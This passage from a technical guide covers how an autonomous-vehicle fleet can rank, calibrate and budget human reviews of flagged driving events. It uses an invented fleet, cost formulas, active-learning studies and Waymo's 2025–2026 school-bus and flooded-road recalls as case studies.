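where $n$ is the number of repeats a week, $T$ is the number of extra weeks until someone else finds the fault, $q$ is the chance that a repeat injures someone, and $H$ is the cost of an injury. The Austin school district counted an average of 1.5 illegal passes of its buses a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Suppose a fault recurs at that rate for eight extra weeks, one repeat in a thousand injures someone, and an injury costs 5 million dollars. The miss then costs 60,000 dollars.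 If only one repeat in ten thousand causes an injury, it costs 6,000 dollars. A fuller estimate would add the chance of a recall or a suspension, multiplied by what that would cost.

A team should log missed hazards and false alarms separately because their costs differ so much. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use the example of an onboard monitor that either allows the car's planned path or intervenes. Their invented log of 50,000 decisions contains two needless interventions and two missed dangers, which a coarser log would record only as four failures. They show that an assessor who relies on coarse logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious. In triage, four errors could cost 20 dollars if all were false alarms, or 240,000 dollars if all were missed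 hazards.

### The rule for a single event

Suppose an event has probability $p$ of being hazardous. If nobody reviews it, the expected loss is $pM$. A review costs $c$. A review that always catches the hazard is therefore worth doing when

$$pM > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{M}.$$

If a review costs 5 dollars and a missed hazard costs 1,000 dollars, an event is worth reviewing when its probability of being a hazard is above 0.5%. If a missed hazard costs 100,000 dollars, that cut-off falls to 0.005%.

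$M$ should include only the losses that a review can still prevent. Engineers need time to repair a fault after someone finds it, and repeats during that time happen whether or not anyone reviews the clip. The twentieth clip of a fault that engineers are already fixing may have an $M$ close to zero, however dangerous it looks.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss a share $m$ of the hazards they see, a review prevents only $p(1-m)M$ of expected loss. They will also wrongly confirm a share $w$ of harmless events, and each of those costs an engineer some time, $E$. The rule becomes

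$$p(1-m)M > c + (1-p)wE.$$

Suppose reviewers miss 30% of hazards and wrongly confirm 2% of harmless events, and each wrong confirmation costs 100 dollars of an engineer's time. If a miss still costs 1,000 dollars, the cut-off for review rises from 0.5% to about 1%, so fewer events are worth reviewing.

The same reasoning shows when to pay for a second review. Suppose an event had a 2% chance of being hazardous, and a reviewer who misses 30% of hazards judged it safe. The chance that it is hazardous is still about 0.6%. If a miss costs 1,000 dollars, a second reviewer with the same miss rate would prevent about 4 dollars of expected loss, which is less than the review costs. If a miss costs 100,000 dollars, the second review would prevent over 400 dollars of expected loss.

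### Ranking events under a fixed budget

With a fixed budget, many events that pass the test will still go unreviewed. The team should rank events by $pM$, probability times severity, and review them in that order until the budget runs out.

A car driving smoothly past a stopped school bus might have a 0.2% chance of being hazardous and a miss cost of 100,000 dollars, for an expected loss of 200 dollars. A hard stop behind a slow car might have a 2% chance and a miss cost of 1,000 dollars, for an expected loss of 20 dollars. Sorting by probability alone would put the hard stop first, although reviewing the school-bus event is worth ten times as much.

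If some clips take longer to watch, the team should divide the loss that each review prevents by the review time. Reviewing a school-bus clip that takes 15 minutes prevents about 13 dollars of loss per minute, and reviewing a three-minute clip of the hard stop prevents about 7, so the bus still comes first.

Where a team stops reviewing implies an upper limit on the cost it assigns to a miss, even if the team never discusses that cost. If it decides that an event with a 0.5% chance of being hazardous is not worth a 5-dollar review, it puts the cost of a miss at no more than 1,000 dollars. The invented fleet stops at the 2,000th event on its list. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, that event has about a 0.45% chance of being hazardous if the detector's AUC is 75%, so the fleet puts the cost of a miss at no more than about 1,100 dollars.

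The table shows how many events would be worth reviewing with that detector at other values, assuming that all misses are equally serious and reviewers make no mistakes.

| Cost of a miss, dollars (illustrative fleet) | Lowest probability worth reviewing | Events reviewed | Hazards found | Review cost, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1,500 | 11 | 7,500 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 31,700 | 68 | 159,000 |
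| 10,000 | 0.05% | 59,900 | 89 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 99,600 | 100 | 498,000 |

A cost of 100,000 dollars per miss is probably too high for an average hazard, because most near-crashes never lead to an injury and many hazards repeat a fault that engineers already know about. If a miss did cost that much, the fleet should review almost everything, and a budget of 2,000 would look far too small.

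### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule requires the probability that an event is hazardous, but an anomaly score isn't a probability. Calibration uses reviewers' labels to convert scores into probabilities. The probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 2% of the events assigned a 2% probability turn out to be hazardous.

A team can calibrate a score in four steps:

1. Divide the month's events into bands by score and draw events at random from every band, including the lowest.
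2. Have reviewers label them without seeing the scores.
3. Fit a curve from score to probability, giving each label a weight equal to the number of events it represents.
4. Check the curve on labelled events that played no part in fitting it.

A common choice of curve is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta s)}},$$

where $s$ is the score and the labels determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Isotonic regression is an alternative that assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Neither method helps if the score has no relation to danger. The curve would then come out nearly flat, with every event close to the base rate.

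A classifier trained on hazard labels needs the same treatment, because teams usually train it on a mix with a much higher share of hazards than the fleet produces. Suppose half the training events were hazardous and the classifier gives a new event a 90% chance of being a hazard, which is odds of 9 to 1. In the invented fleet, the odds of a hazard are about a thousand times lower than in the training mix, so the real chance is about 0.9%.

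Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, tested the probabilities given by Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each. They used it to extract facts from police officers' written accounts of crashes in Texas and compared its output with 2,416 human judgments of the same accounts. Jev ranked the accounts well but overstated how common the facts were. Recalibrating it on the human labels cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. Of two large language models tested on the same records, only one was well calibrated without adjustment, so a team has to check the calibration of each model it uses.

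Jev also gives probabilities to only two decimal places, and its lowest value was higher than the true frequency of several of the facts. A fleet's screening model could easily have the same limit. It would then have to score an event with a 0.2% chance as either 0 or 1%, which would drop the event from the list or overstate its risk fivefold.

Measured agreement also depends on the reference labels. When Rafe and Das compared the model with the boxes officers had ticked on the crash forms, kappa understated how faithfully the model had read the accounts by a median of 0.26. Fleets that calibrate against proxy labels, such as a braking threshold, could be similarly misled.

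Calibration is hardest at the bottom of the list, where hazards are rarest. If reviewers find no hazards in 600 random events from a score band, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%, which is the cut-off when a missed hazard costs 1,000 dollars. To rule out a rate of 0.05%, they would need to review about 6,000 events and find no hazards. The team also has to recheck the calibration curve whenever a new camera, city or software version shifts the scores.

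For judging a cut-off, Rafe and Das point to net benefit, a measure from medical research. Counted in hazards, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{hazards found} - \text{false alarms} \times \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the lowest probability worth reviewing. At a cut-off of 0.5%, the detector with an AUC of 75% finds 14 hazards in 2,000 reviews and has a net benefit of about 4 hazards. Random review finds 2 and has a net benefit of about −8, so at that price it would be better to review nothing.

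### Objections to putting a price on harm

The most serious objection is that a company may count only its own losses, and so value a child's safety at whatever it expects to pay in compensation, fines and lost business. The child crossing in front of the bus never agreed to that trade and gets none of the savings. A team can partly meet the objection by counting everyone's losses in full, as governments do when they decide which roads to improve, but the people at risk still have no say.

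The cost of a miss is also largely guesswork. Changing only the assumed chance that a repeat injures someone lowered it from $60,000 to $6,000. In the invented fleet, that would cut the number of events worth reviewing from about 98,000 to about 39,000.

Expected cost also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A certain loss of 1,000 dollars and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 10 million dollars have the same expected cost, but only the second could close the company.

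A team can't avoid putting a price on harm, because any limit on reviews implies one. If the team writes the price down, an auditor can at least dispute it. Uncertainty about the price also does less damage to a ranking than to a cut-off, because the order of the events doesn't change if every miss cost is wrong by the same factor.

The main alternative is a fixed recall target, such as finding 90% of all hazardous events whatever it costs. Dingus and colleagues set such a target for the 100-Car triggers, aiming to miss fewer than 10% of valid events. People who would never agree on the value of an injury may still agree on a recall target, and the target stays the same when money is short.

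A recall target can be expensive to meet. With the 75% detector, the invented fleet would need about 62,900 reviews to find 90 of its 100 hazards, at a cost of about 315,000 dollars a month. To find them within 2,000 reviews, it would need a detector with an AUC of about 99%. A team that sets this target and keeps the 75% detector is in effect agreeing to pay up to about 10,800 dollars for each additional hazard.

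A single recall target also treats all hazards alike, so a team could meet it by finding the mild ones and missing the worst. And the team can't know whether it has met the target without estimating how many hazards it missed. A sensible compromise is to set a high recall target for hazards that could plausibly kill or seriously injure someone, and to rank everything else by probability times severity.

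### The school-bus recall

Waymo's school-bus recall shows that many of the problems a fault causes can come after the company has found it. According to recall report 25E084, which Waymo filed with NHTSA in December 2025, the fault involved a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and drive on. The feature wasn't new, but a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour.

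| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is still out |
| 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations for this behaviour |
| October 2025 | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October 2025 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule |
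| 5 to 17 November 2025 | The fix reaches every affected car |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a school bus after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles |

The news story that prompted the investigation was about a single incident in Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, close to students who were getting off.

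Public records do not show what Waymo's triage flagged. The closest evidence is the recall report's statement that Waymo identified the 22 September event "through field monitoring", which could mean a trigger, a model, a remote worker or a report from the street. The report gives no date for the first review. Waymo must have had some way of counting such events by October, because its engineers were analysing a rise in them, but outsiders cannot tell how many the triage ranked highly or left out, or how many reviewers opened.

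If Waymo did spot the September event at once, better triage would have prevented few of the 12 citations, because all of them came after that event and the first cars didn't get the fix until 44 days after it. Pausing service near schools would have cut the risk sooner. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off hours, and Waymo refused, according to Quartz. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company by email whether it had stopped or planned to.

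When the district made its request on 20 November, it said that five violations had happened after Waymo told it on 5 November that the software updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because the rollout continued until 17 November, but that can't explain the violations in January. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, from School Transportation News, reports that the district had counted 24 violations in all by mid-January.

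The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is also investigating these incidents. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the one on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

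This event would have been easy to find with a trigger that flags every case in which a car sends a query about a school bus and then moves off while the bus is still stopped. Such cases are probably few, and many would be hazardous, so even a team that gives little weight to missed hazards should review them all.

NHTSA's recall query will examine what caused the incidents after the fix. "A majority" of all the incidents the agency counted happened in that period, but it is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. In one of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

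The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix doesn't show that the fix did nothing. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when the fix finished rolling out, and NHTSA kept collecting reports for much longer after that. Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it had halved the weekly rate. To judge how well it worked, people would need NHTSA to publish incident counts by date and the number of school buses the cars met.

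Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same reply. Citations are an incomplete measure because they include only the passes that someone recorded and chose to penalise. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

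### The flooded-road recall

Waymo responded much faster to an incident on a flooded road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles but lists only one event. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. This happened in San Antonio and nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web (2026).

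The same day, Waymo restricted driving in places and weather with a higher risk of flooding. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, before the company had a final software fix. Waymo lost some trips because of the restrictions, but they reduced repeat incidents while engineers worked on a repair.

The recall report doesn't describe how Waymo learned of the event, so it isn't evidence for or against the company's triage. But the car had detected the water before it drove on. A trigger for cars that keep going after detecting deep water could flag a similar event, even if the car braked too gently to cross any motion threshold.

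## Spend the labelling budget

Ranking events by probability times severity puts the most valuable reviews first, but the probabilities come from earlier reviews, so this month's labels affect next month's ranking as well as this month's count of hazards. A team that reviews only its top-ranked events gets better at finding the kinds of hazards it already finds and learns little about the others.

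### Four ways to choose the next event

Active learning means letting a model choose which examples people label next. Most methods use one of four rules, or a mixture of them.

| Pick the events that are | Good for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | Finding hazards now | The queue fills with one kind of event, and nobody checks the low scores |
| Most uncertain | Learning where harmless ends and hazardous begins | It picks clips that nobody could judge, such as blurred or distant scenes |
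| Most different from those already labelled | Finding kinds of event that nobody has reviewed | It picks sensor faults and harmless oddities |
| Random | Estimating what the other rules miss | It finds about 2 hazards in 2,000 reviews of the invented fleet |

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is highest when the model gives each answer 50%. In the invented fleet, a well-calibrated detector with an AUC of 75% would give even its top event only about a 4% chance of being hazardous. Entropy rises with probability all the way up to 50%, so the most uncertain events are simply the highest-scoring ones. Uncertainty adds something here only if the team measures it differently, for example by how much two detectors disagree.

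*DQS* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2025) compared all four rules on simulated recordings of a car's powertrain. An anomaly detector scored the recordings, an expert labelled a few in each of five rounds, and the labels set the threshold for flagging. The method found the most different recordings by comparing the shapes of their anomaly-score curves. The table gives F1 scores after 28 days of data. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

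| Rule | 5 labels | 25 labels | 50 labels | 50 labels, 30% of them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Highest score | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Most uncertain | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Most different | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Without labels, the threshold gave an F1 of 0.04, compared with 0.68 for the best possible threshold. The diversity rule clearly helped when labels were scarce. The rest of the table is noisy, with standard deviations of up to 0.25, and the diversity rule even scored better with wrong labels than with right ones. Wrong labels hurt the random rule's scores most, which matters for fleets because tired reviewers mislabel events. The labels only moved a threshold, which doesn't change the order of events, and a fleet that always reviews its top 2,000 events needs a better order.

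### Learning from reviewers' answers

Active Anomaly Discovery uses each answer to change the order. Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, applied it to the isolation forest. It works as follows:

1. Build an isolation forest and score every event, without any labels.
2. Show a reviewer the highest-scoring event that nobody has reviewed.
3. Adjust the forest's weights so that confirmed hazards score above a cutoff and harmless events score below it. The recommended cutoff is the score 3% of the way down the list.
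4. Score every event again and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The trees themselves never change. In a plain forest, every cut on an event's path counts equally, whereas here each group that a cut creates has its own weight, and an event's score $s(x)$ is the sum of the weights of the groups it passes through. Leaving out two minor terms, the algorithm chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

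$$\frac{100}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A}\max(0,\, q - s(x)) + \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\max(0,\, s(x) - q) + \lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the set of confirmed hazards, $N$ the set of events that reviewers marked harmless, $q$ the cutoff and $w_0$ the starting weights. The factor of 100 makes it much worse to rank a confirmed hazard too low than a harmless event too high. The last term stops a few answers from changing the weights too far.

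A simpler version gives weights only to the final group an event reaches in each tree, and it did almost as well in the tests. You can work through a small update to this version by hand. Suppose there are two trees, one that splits events by braking and one by whether a stopped school bus is nearby. Each final group's weight starts at minus the number of cuts needed to reach it, and the cutoff is −5.5.

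| Event (invented) | Braking tree | School-bus tree | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop at a red light | −1 | −3 | −4 | −6 |
| Smooth drive past a stopped school bus | −3 | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Ordinary driving | −3 | −3 | −6 | −7 |

The hard stop ranks first, and the reviewer marks it harmless. Its score is 1.5 above the cutoff, so the algorithm lowers the weights of both its groups. With a step of 1, the hard-braking group goes from −1 to −2 and the no-bus group from −3 to −4. The hard stop now scores −6. The school-bus event is in neither group, so it stays at −5 and moves to the top of the list. When the reviewer confirms it as a hazard, the weights don't change, because its score is already above the cutoff.

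The update also lowers the scores of all other hard stops with no bus nearby without anyone having to watch them, which saves a lot of reviewing. But in this tiny forest it also lowers the score of a hard stop for a cyclist, because neither tree can tell a cyclist from a red light, and feedback can't separate events that the features don't distinguish.

Das and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets, including mammograms and network attacks, with a simulated analyst who answered 60 or 100 queries. With feedback, the method never did worse than the plain forest and sometimes found twice as many anomalies. But the simulated analyst made no mistakes, and anomalies made up 0.9% to 7% of each dataset, compared with 0.1% in the invented fleet.

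The algorithm learns more slowly when hazards are rare. In the invented fleet, about 3 of the detector's top 225 events would be hazards, so reviewers would label nearly all the early events "harmless". *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (2019) analyses a simplified case with two detectors, in which the number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the chance that a queried event is an anomaly. If hazards were ten times rarer in the queue, the algorithm would need about ten times as many labels.

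### Newer methods and how few labels they need

Astronomers have done much of the recent work, because they also have too many recordings to inspect. PineForest, described in *Supernova scores for active anomaly detection* (2026), discards trees instead of re-weighting them. After each answer, it grows new random trees and drops those that agree least with the expert's labels so far. Initial experiments suggest that as few as ten earlier labels can speed up the search significantly.

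*Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (Sreejith and Nichol, 2026) tested PineForest against two other methods that learn from an expert's ratings from 0 to 5. Astronomaly starts with an isolation forest, then re-ranks objects by predicted rating. Protege needs no anomaly scores and picks objects with a high or uncertain predicted rating.

| Found in the first 100 objects inspected | PineForest | Protege | Astronomaly |
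|---|---|---|---|
| Variable stars, from brightness records | 78 | 83 | 38 |
| Merging or disturbed galaxies, from images | 70 | 19 | 29 |

Protege came first on one kind of data and last on the other, so a fleet operator can't pick a method from published results alone. The operator can run each method on a past month of labelled events and count the hazards in the first few hundred events it would send for review. The labelled events must include some that the old ranking would have skipped, or the test will favour methods that resemble that ranking.

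The choice of queries matters less when reviewers can see nearly everything. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) found no significant difference between active and passive querying on any of 15 object categories, partly because the budget was large enough to correct all the detector's errors with either method. That finding may not apply to a fleet that reviews 2% of its events. The paper also retracts an earlier single-run result in which passive querying won on 9 of 11 categories.

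The best evidence on how many labels driving video needs is still Pavuluri and colleagues' classifier, which beat the label-free scores after training on 437 labels, about 90 of them positive. At the invented fleet's rate of about 14 hazards per 2,000 reviews, a team would need more than six months to collect that many positives. The team should therefore start with near-crashes from past years and public datasets.

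### Feedback can narrow the search

A detector that learns from its own top-ranked events may find more and more of the same kind of event. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, measured this on accounting records, where auditors also review a short list from a large set. The public ledger they tested on has 102,429 entries, about as many as the invented fleet has events, and contains eight kinds of planted anomaly.

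The system showed a simulated auditor 25 entries at a time, retrained on the answers, and stopped after 100 reviews. Feedback raised the average number of anomalies found from 40.0 to 68.3, but the average number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. In each run, 55 to 60 of the anomalies found were of a single kind, and the system never found four of the eight kinds. A control that retrained without using the answers found 3.3 kinds. The experiment had only three runs on one synthetic ledger, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

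The same could easily happen to a fleet. If reviewers confirm several hard stops behind slow cars, the detector will flag more of them, and precision will rise while reviewers still don't see vehicles smoothly passing school buses. A team should therefore report both how many hazards and how many kinds of hazard its reviewers found each month.

### Selection studies on driving data

Most studies of how to select driving data measure how well a model performs after training on the chosen clips. This goal differs from finding hazards, but the studies show which rules pick informative clips.

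Greer, Antoniussen and colleagues (2024), in *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning*, used entropy to choose scenes for training a detector that locates road users in three dimensions. They started with about 10% of the nuScenes scenes and added about 5% in each round. With 35% of the scenes, the detector's mean average precision was 46.8% with entropy and 44.7% with random choice. With 25% of the scenes, random choice scored slightly higher.

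The entropy rule picked scenes with more trailers and motorcycles and fewer cars. By the last round, its scenes contained about 11% fewer labelled objects than the random ones, so it did better with less labelling work. But Greer and colleagues ran each method only once, so the two-point gap could be partly luck. They also discuss an earlier study by Liang and colleagues, in which entropy seemed to do worse than random choice on the same dataset when the budget counted objects as well as scenes.

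Entropy did badly in a larger test reported in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a planner on 1,000 ten-second clips, added more from a pool of 31,539, and scored its driving out of 100 on collisions, lane keeping, progress and other rules. Their own method, MOSAIC, groups the clips by city and ranks them within each group. It then runs small trials to estimate how much each group improves the planner, and keeps adding clips from whichever group has the largest estimated gain.

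| Clips added | Random | Most uncertain | Most diverse | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.4 | 73.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 |

The planner scored 72.0 before it received any extra clips, so adding 1,000 clips chosen for uncertainty lowered its score slightly. This may be because a planner is most uncertain where several paths are equally good, such as on a wide empty road, and has little to learn there. The diversity rule did nearly as well as MOSAIC and doesn't need the trial runs. The gaps between the methods were much smaller on a second dataset, which its makers had already filtered for difficult driving.

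Neither study took account of how much harm a mistake could do. Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment*, propose adding this for a system that reads traffic lights. Annotators rate how bad it would be if the car misread the light, from negligible to fatal, and tick any factors that could cause a misreading, such as fog or a dirty lens. The criticality score is

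$$\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k e_k\right) \times s,$$

where $f_k$ is 1 if factor $k$ is present and 0 if not, $e_k$ is how much that factor matters, and $s$ is the severity. With invented values of 2 for fog, 1 for a dirty lens and 3 for a fatal outcome, the score is 9. A small model then learns to predict the ratings, so that it can rank images nobody has rated. The selection rule averages criticality with entropy, unfamiliarity and how ambiguous the image looks to people.

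The paper is a proposal and has no results from its planned experiment. Its formula is also flawed for triage because it scores an event zero, however severe the outcome would be, if the annotator sees nothing that could cause a misreading. For example, a robotaxi that passes a school bus in bright sunshine would score zero. A fleet operator could avoid this by giving every event a small minimum exposure.

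### Waymo's rare example mining and what came after

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) separates two reasons why a model struggles with an object. The object may be "rare", meaning the training data contain few like it, or "hard", meaning anyone would struggle with it, for example because it is mostly hidden. More labels help with rare objects but do little for hard ones.

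They trained a vehicle detector on a labelled tenth of Waymo's public dataset, then chose 1,268 more vehicles to label, about 3% of the rest. One method estimated how common each vehicle's features were in the training data and picked the vehicles with the rarest. Another trained five detectors and picked the vehicles they disagreed about most, after removing any over 50 metres away or with few laser points. To check the methods, they used vehicles longer than seven metres, which are known to be rare.

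| How the 1,268 vehicles were chosen | Share that were large |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement between five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without the hard cases | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, without the hard cases | 31.9% |

Removing the hard cases alone nearly doubled the share of rare vehicles. The full method, which also used a stronger model to label everything else automatically, improved average precision on large vehicles by 31% over training without the extra human labels. Labelling the vehicles that the detector got most wrong gave an average precision of 86.5%, compared with 87.3% for random choice, even though that rule used the correct labels to find the errors. Fleets have a similar problem with clips shot through rain or from far away, which can take up many reviews without improving the detector.

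*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) argues that the most useful clips, rare or not, are those that expose ambiguous decisions, complex interactions or the limits of the driving policy. It recommends human labels for these clips and automatic labels for routine driving.

Waymo built its later WOD-E2E dataset using descriptions of difficult driving instead of a density score. Xu and colleagues wrote criteria for ten types of scenario and put everything else in an eleventh. The criteria include a cyclist losing control nearby, a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility, and a route change caused by a road closure. Software checked these criteria against Waymo's automatically generated labels for the map, nearby road users and their predicted movements. Waymo also used Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to search for scenes containing particular unusual objects.

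This search cut 6.4 million miles to 6,888. Although the search criteria were this specific, people then rejected seven in ten of those miles as not rare enough. The finished dataset has 4,021 segments, and the largest groups are junctions, debris and pedestrians. School buses appear in none of the published criteria, and the special-vehicle criteria cover only emergency vehicles, which shows how easily a list of scenario types can leave out a hazard.

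### Near-duplicates, quotas and urgent cases

If a badly timed depot gate causes 300 hard stops a month, those stops could fill hundreds of the top positions in the review queue. Jiang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by having people label each vehicle once for the whole time it appears in the recording, then deleting every other detection of it from the list. A fleet operator can group events with the same location, trigger and software version and similar embeddings, then review a few from each group.

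Reviewers should see the highest-scoring event in each group and several random ones. Finding five random events harmless isn't enough to rule out hazards in a group of 300. Even if 45% of the group were hazardous, five random picks would all be harmless about one time in twenty. The unreviewed events should therefore stay eligible for random review. If reviewers confirm a hazard, the size of the group gives engineers a first idea of how often the fault might occur, and reviewing more clips of it can wait until there is a fix to check.

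Quotas stop common hazards from crowding out rare ones. Gronewald and colleagues use a fair-share rule to judge detectors, and a team can use the same rule to divide reviews. Each type of hazard gets an equal share, and any type with too few candidates to use its share passes the rest on. Suppose the invented fleet has 350 reviews for five types of candidate event:

| Type | Candidates | Reviews |
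|---|---|---|
| Moving near a stopped school bus | 30 | 30 |
| Entering a closed lane | 40 | 40 |
| Close to an emergency vehicle | 60 | 60 |
| Close pass of a cyclist | 700 | 110 |
| Close pass of a pedestrian | 900 | 110 |

An equal share would be 70 reviews. The first three types can't fill theirs, so the remaining 220 reviews go to the other two. A team can also give more weight to the types that could cause the worst harm. Like searches by description, quotas miss hazards that nobody has listed.

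Some events shouldn't wait in any queue, such as a suspected contact, a reported injury, or a case where a car sent remote staff a question about a school bus and then moved off while the bus was still stopped. An on-call reviewer should see these within hours, partly because serious crashes in the United States must be reported within five days.

### A monthly split of the 2,000 reviews

The split below is one reasonable starting point for the invented fleet. The numbers are judgements, and a team should change them as its own results come in.

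| Share (illustrative fleet) | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Urgent cases | 100 |
| Top of the ranking, after grouping near-duplicates | 900 |
| Quotas by hazard type | 350 |
| Events least like any already reviewed | 100 |
| Events on which detectors disagree | 50 |
| Random events from everything left over | 200 |
| Second and third opinions | 250 |
| Known hazards hidden in the queue | 50 |

The first six shares cover 1,700 different events, which need about 247 extra reviews at the second-opinion rate suggested earlier. The 50 hidden hazards measure how many hazards reviewers miss.

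The ranking gets the most reviews because it is the best general guide to danger. Under the bell-curve assumption, the detector with an AUC of 75% would find about 8 hazards in its top 900 events and about 12 in its top 1,700. Splitting the budget therefore loses about 4 of the ranking's hazards, which the other 800 reviews have to make up for. If one in fifty of the quota events is hazardous, the quotas alone find 7. They also find hazards the ranking might have missed entirely, such as smooth passes of school buses.

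The team should do the 900 reviews in weekly batches of about 225 and update the detector after each batch, so that one week's false alarms don't fill the next week's queue. Unused reviews set aside for urgent cases go to events chosen by the ranking. If there are more than 100 urgent cases, the extra ones use reviews meant for the ranked events.

The 100 least familiar events are the main defence against the narrowing that Gronewald and colleagues found. Many will be sensor faults, so checking the sensor data first will save some reviews. The 50 disagreement reviews go to events that one detector ranks near the top and another ranks in the bottom half, since at least one of the two must be badly wrong.

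The random share will find no hazards in about five months out of six. The team shouldn't cut it when money is short, because it is used to estimate what the triage missed. It is also the only share that gives the detector labels from ordinary driving. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) uses a variant that combines the top-scoring samples with an equal number of random ones from every score band, so people also check some events the detector scores as normal.

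After several months, the team can compare how many hazards, and how many new kinds of hazard, are found per 100 reviews in each share of the budget, and move reviews accordingly. A single month is too short for this comparison, because a share of 50 or 100 reviews can miss every hazard by bad luck.

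## Measure how many hazards the triage misses

The random events in the monthly split seldom include a hazard, but a team needs them to estimate how many hazards its ranking misses. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the invented fleet now has a better ranking, uses all 2,000 reviews on the top-ranked events, and has a separate budget for audits. Reviewers find 60 hazards and make no mistakes.

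Precision is 60 out of 2,000, or 3%, and the team can calculate it from the events it reviewed. Recall is 60 divided by all the hazards in the month's 100,000 events, and nobody has watched 98,000 of those events. Recall is 60% if the unwatched events contain 40 hazards and 10% if they contain 540, and the team can't tell which from the events it reviewed.

The same problem occurs outside driving. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines job adverts that a language model had labelled as remote or not. Nearly all the "remote" labels were correct, so checking a sample of them would have suggested that the labelling was reliable. Removing the few wrong ones barely changed the estimated effect on pay. The bias in that estimate came from the remote jobs the model had missed, and it depended on both how many it missed and which ones.

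### Recall at budget, lift and the ceiling

If reviewers find $f$ of the $n$ hazards among $N$ events by opening $k$ of them, then

$$\text{recall at budget} = \frac{f}{n} \le \min\left(1, \frac{k}{n}\right), \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{f/k}{n/N}.$$

Lift compares the result with random review. In the invented fleet, it is 3% divided by 0.1%, or 30. Even a perfect ranking couldn't exceed 50, because there are only 100 hazards to find.

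When the budget is smaller than the number of hazards, recall can't reach 100%. Pavuluri and colleagues report recall within the top ten of a list of 83 clips, 20 of which were worth reviewing. Ten reviews can cover at most half of those 20, so their classifier's recall of 30% was 60% of the maximum. Its lift was about 2.5 out of a possible 4.1, so it can't be compared directly with the lift of 30 in the invented fleet.

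### Recall by type of hazard

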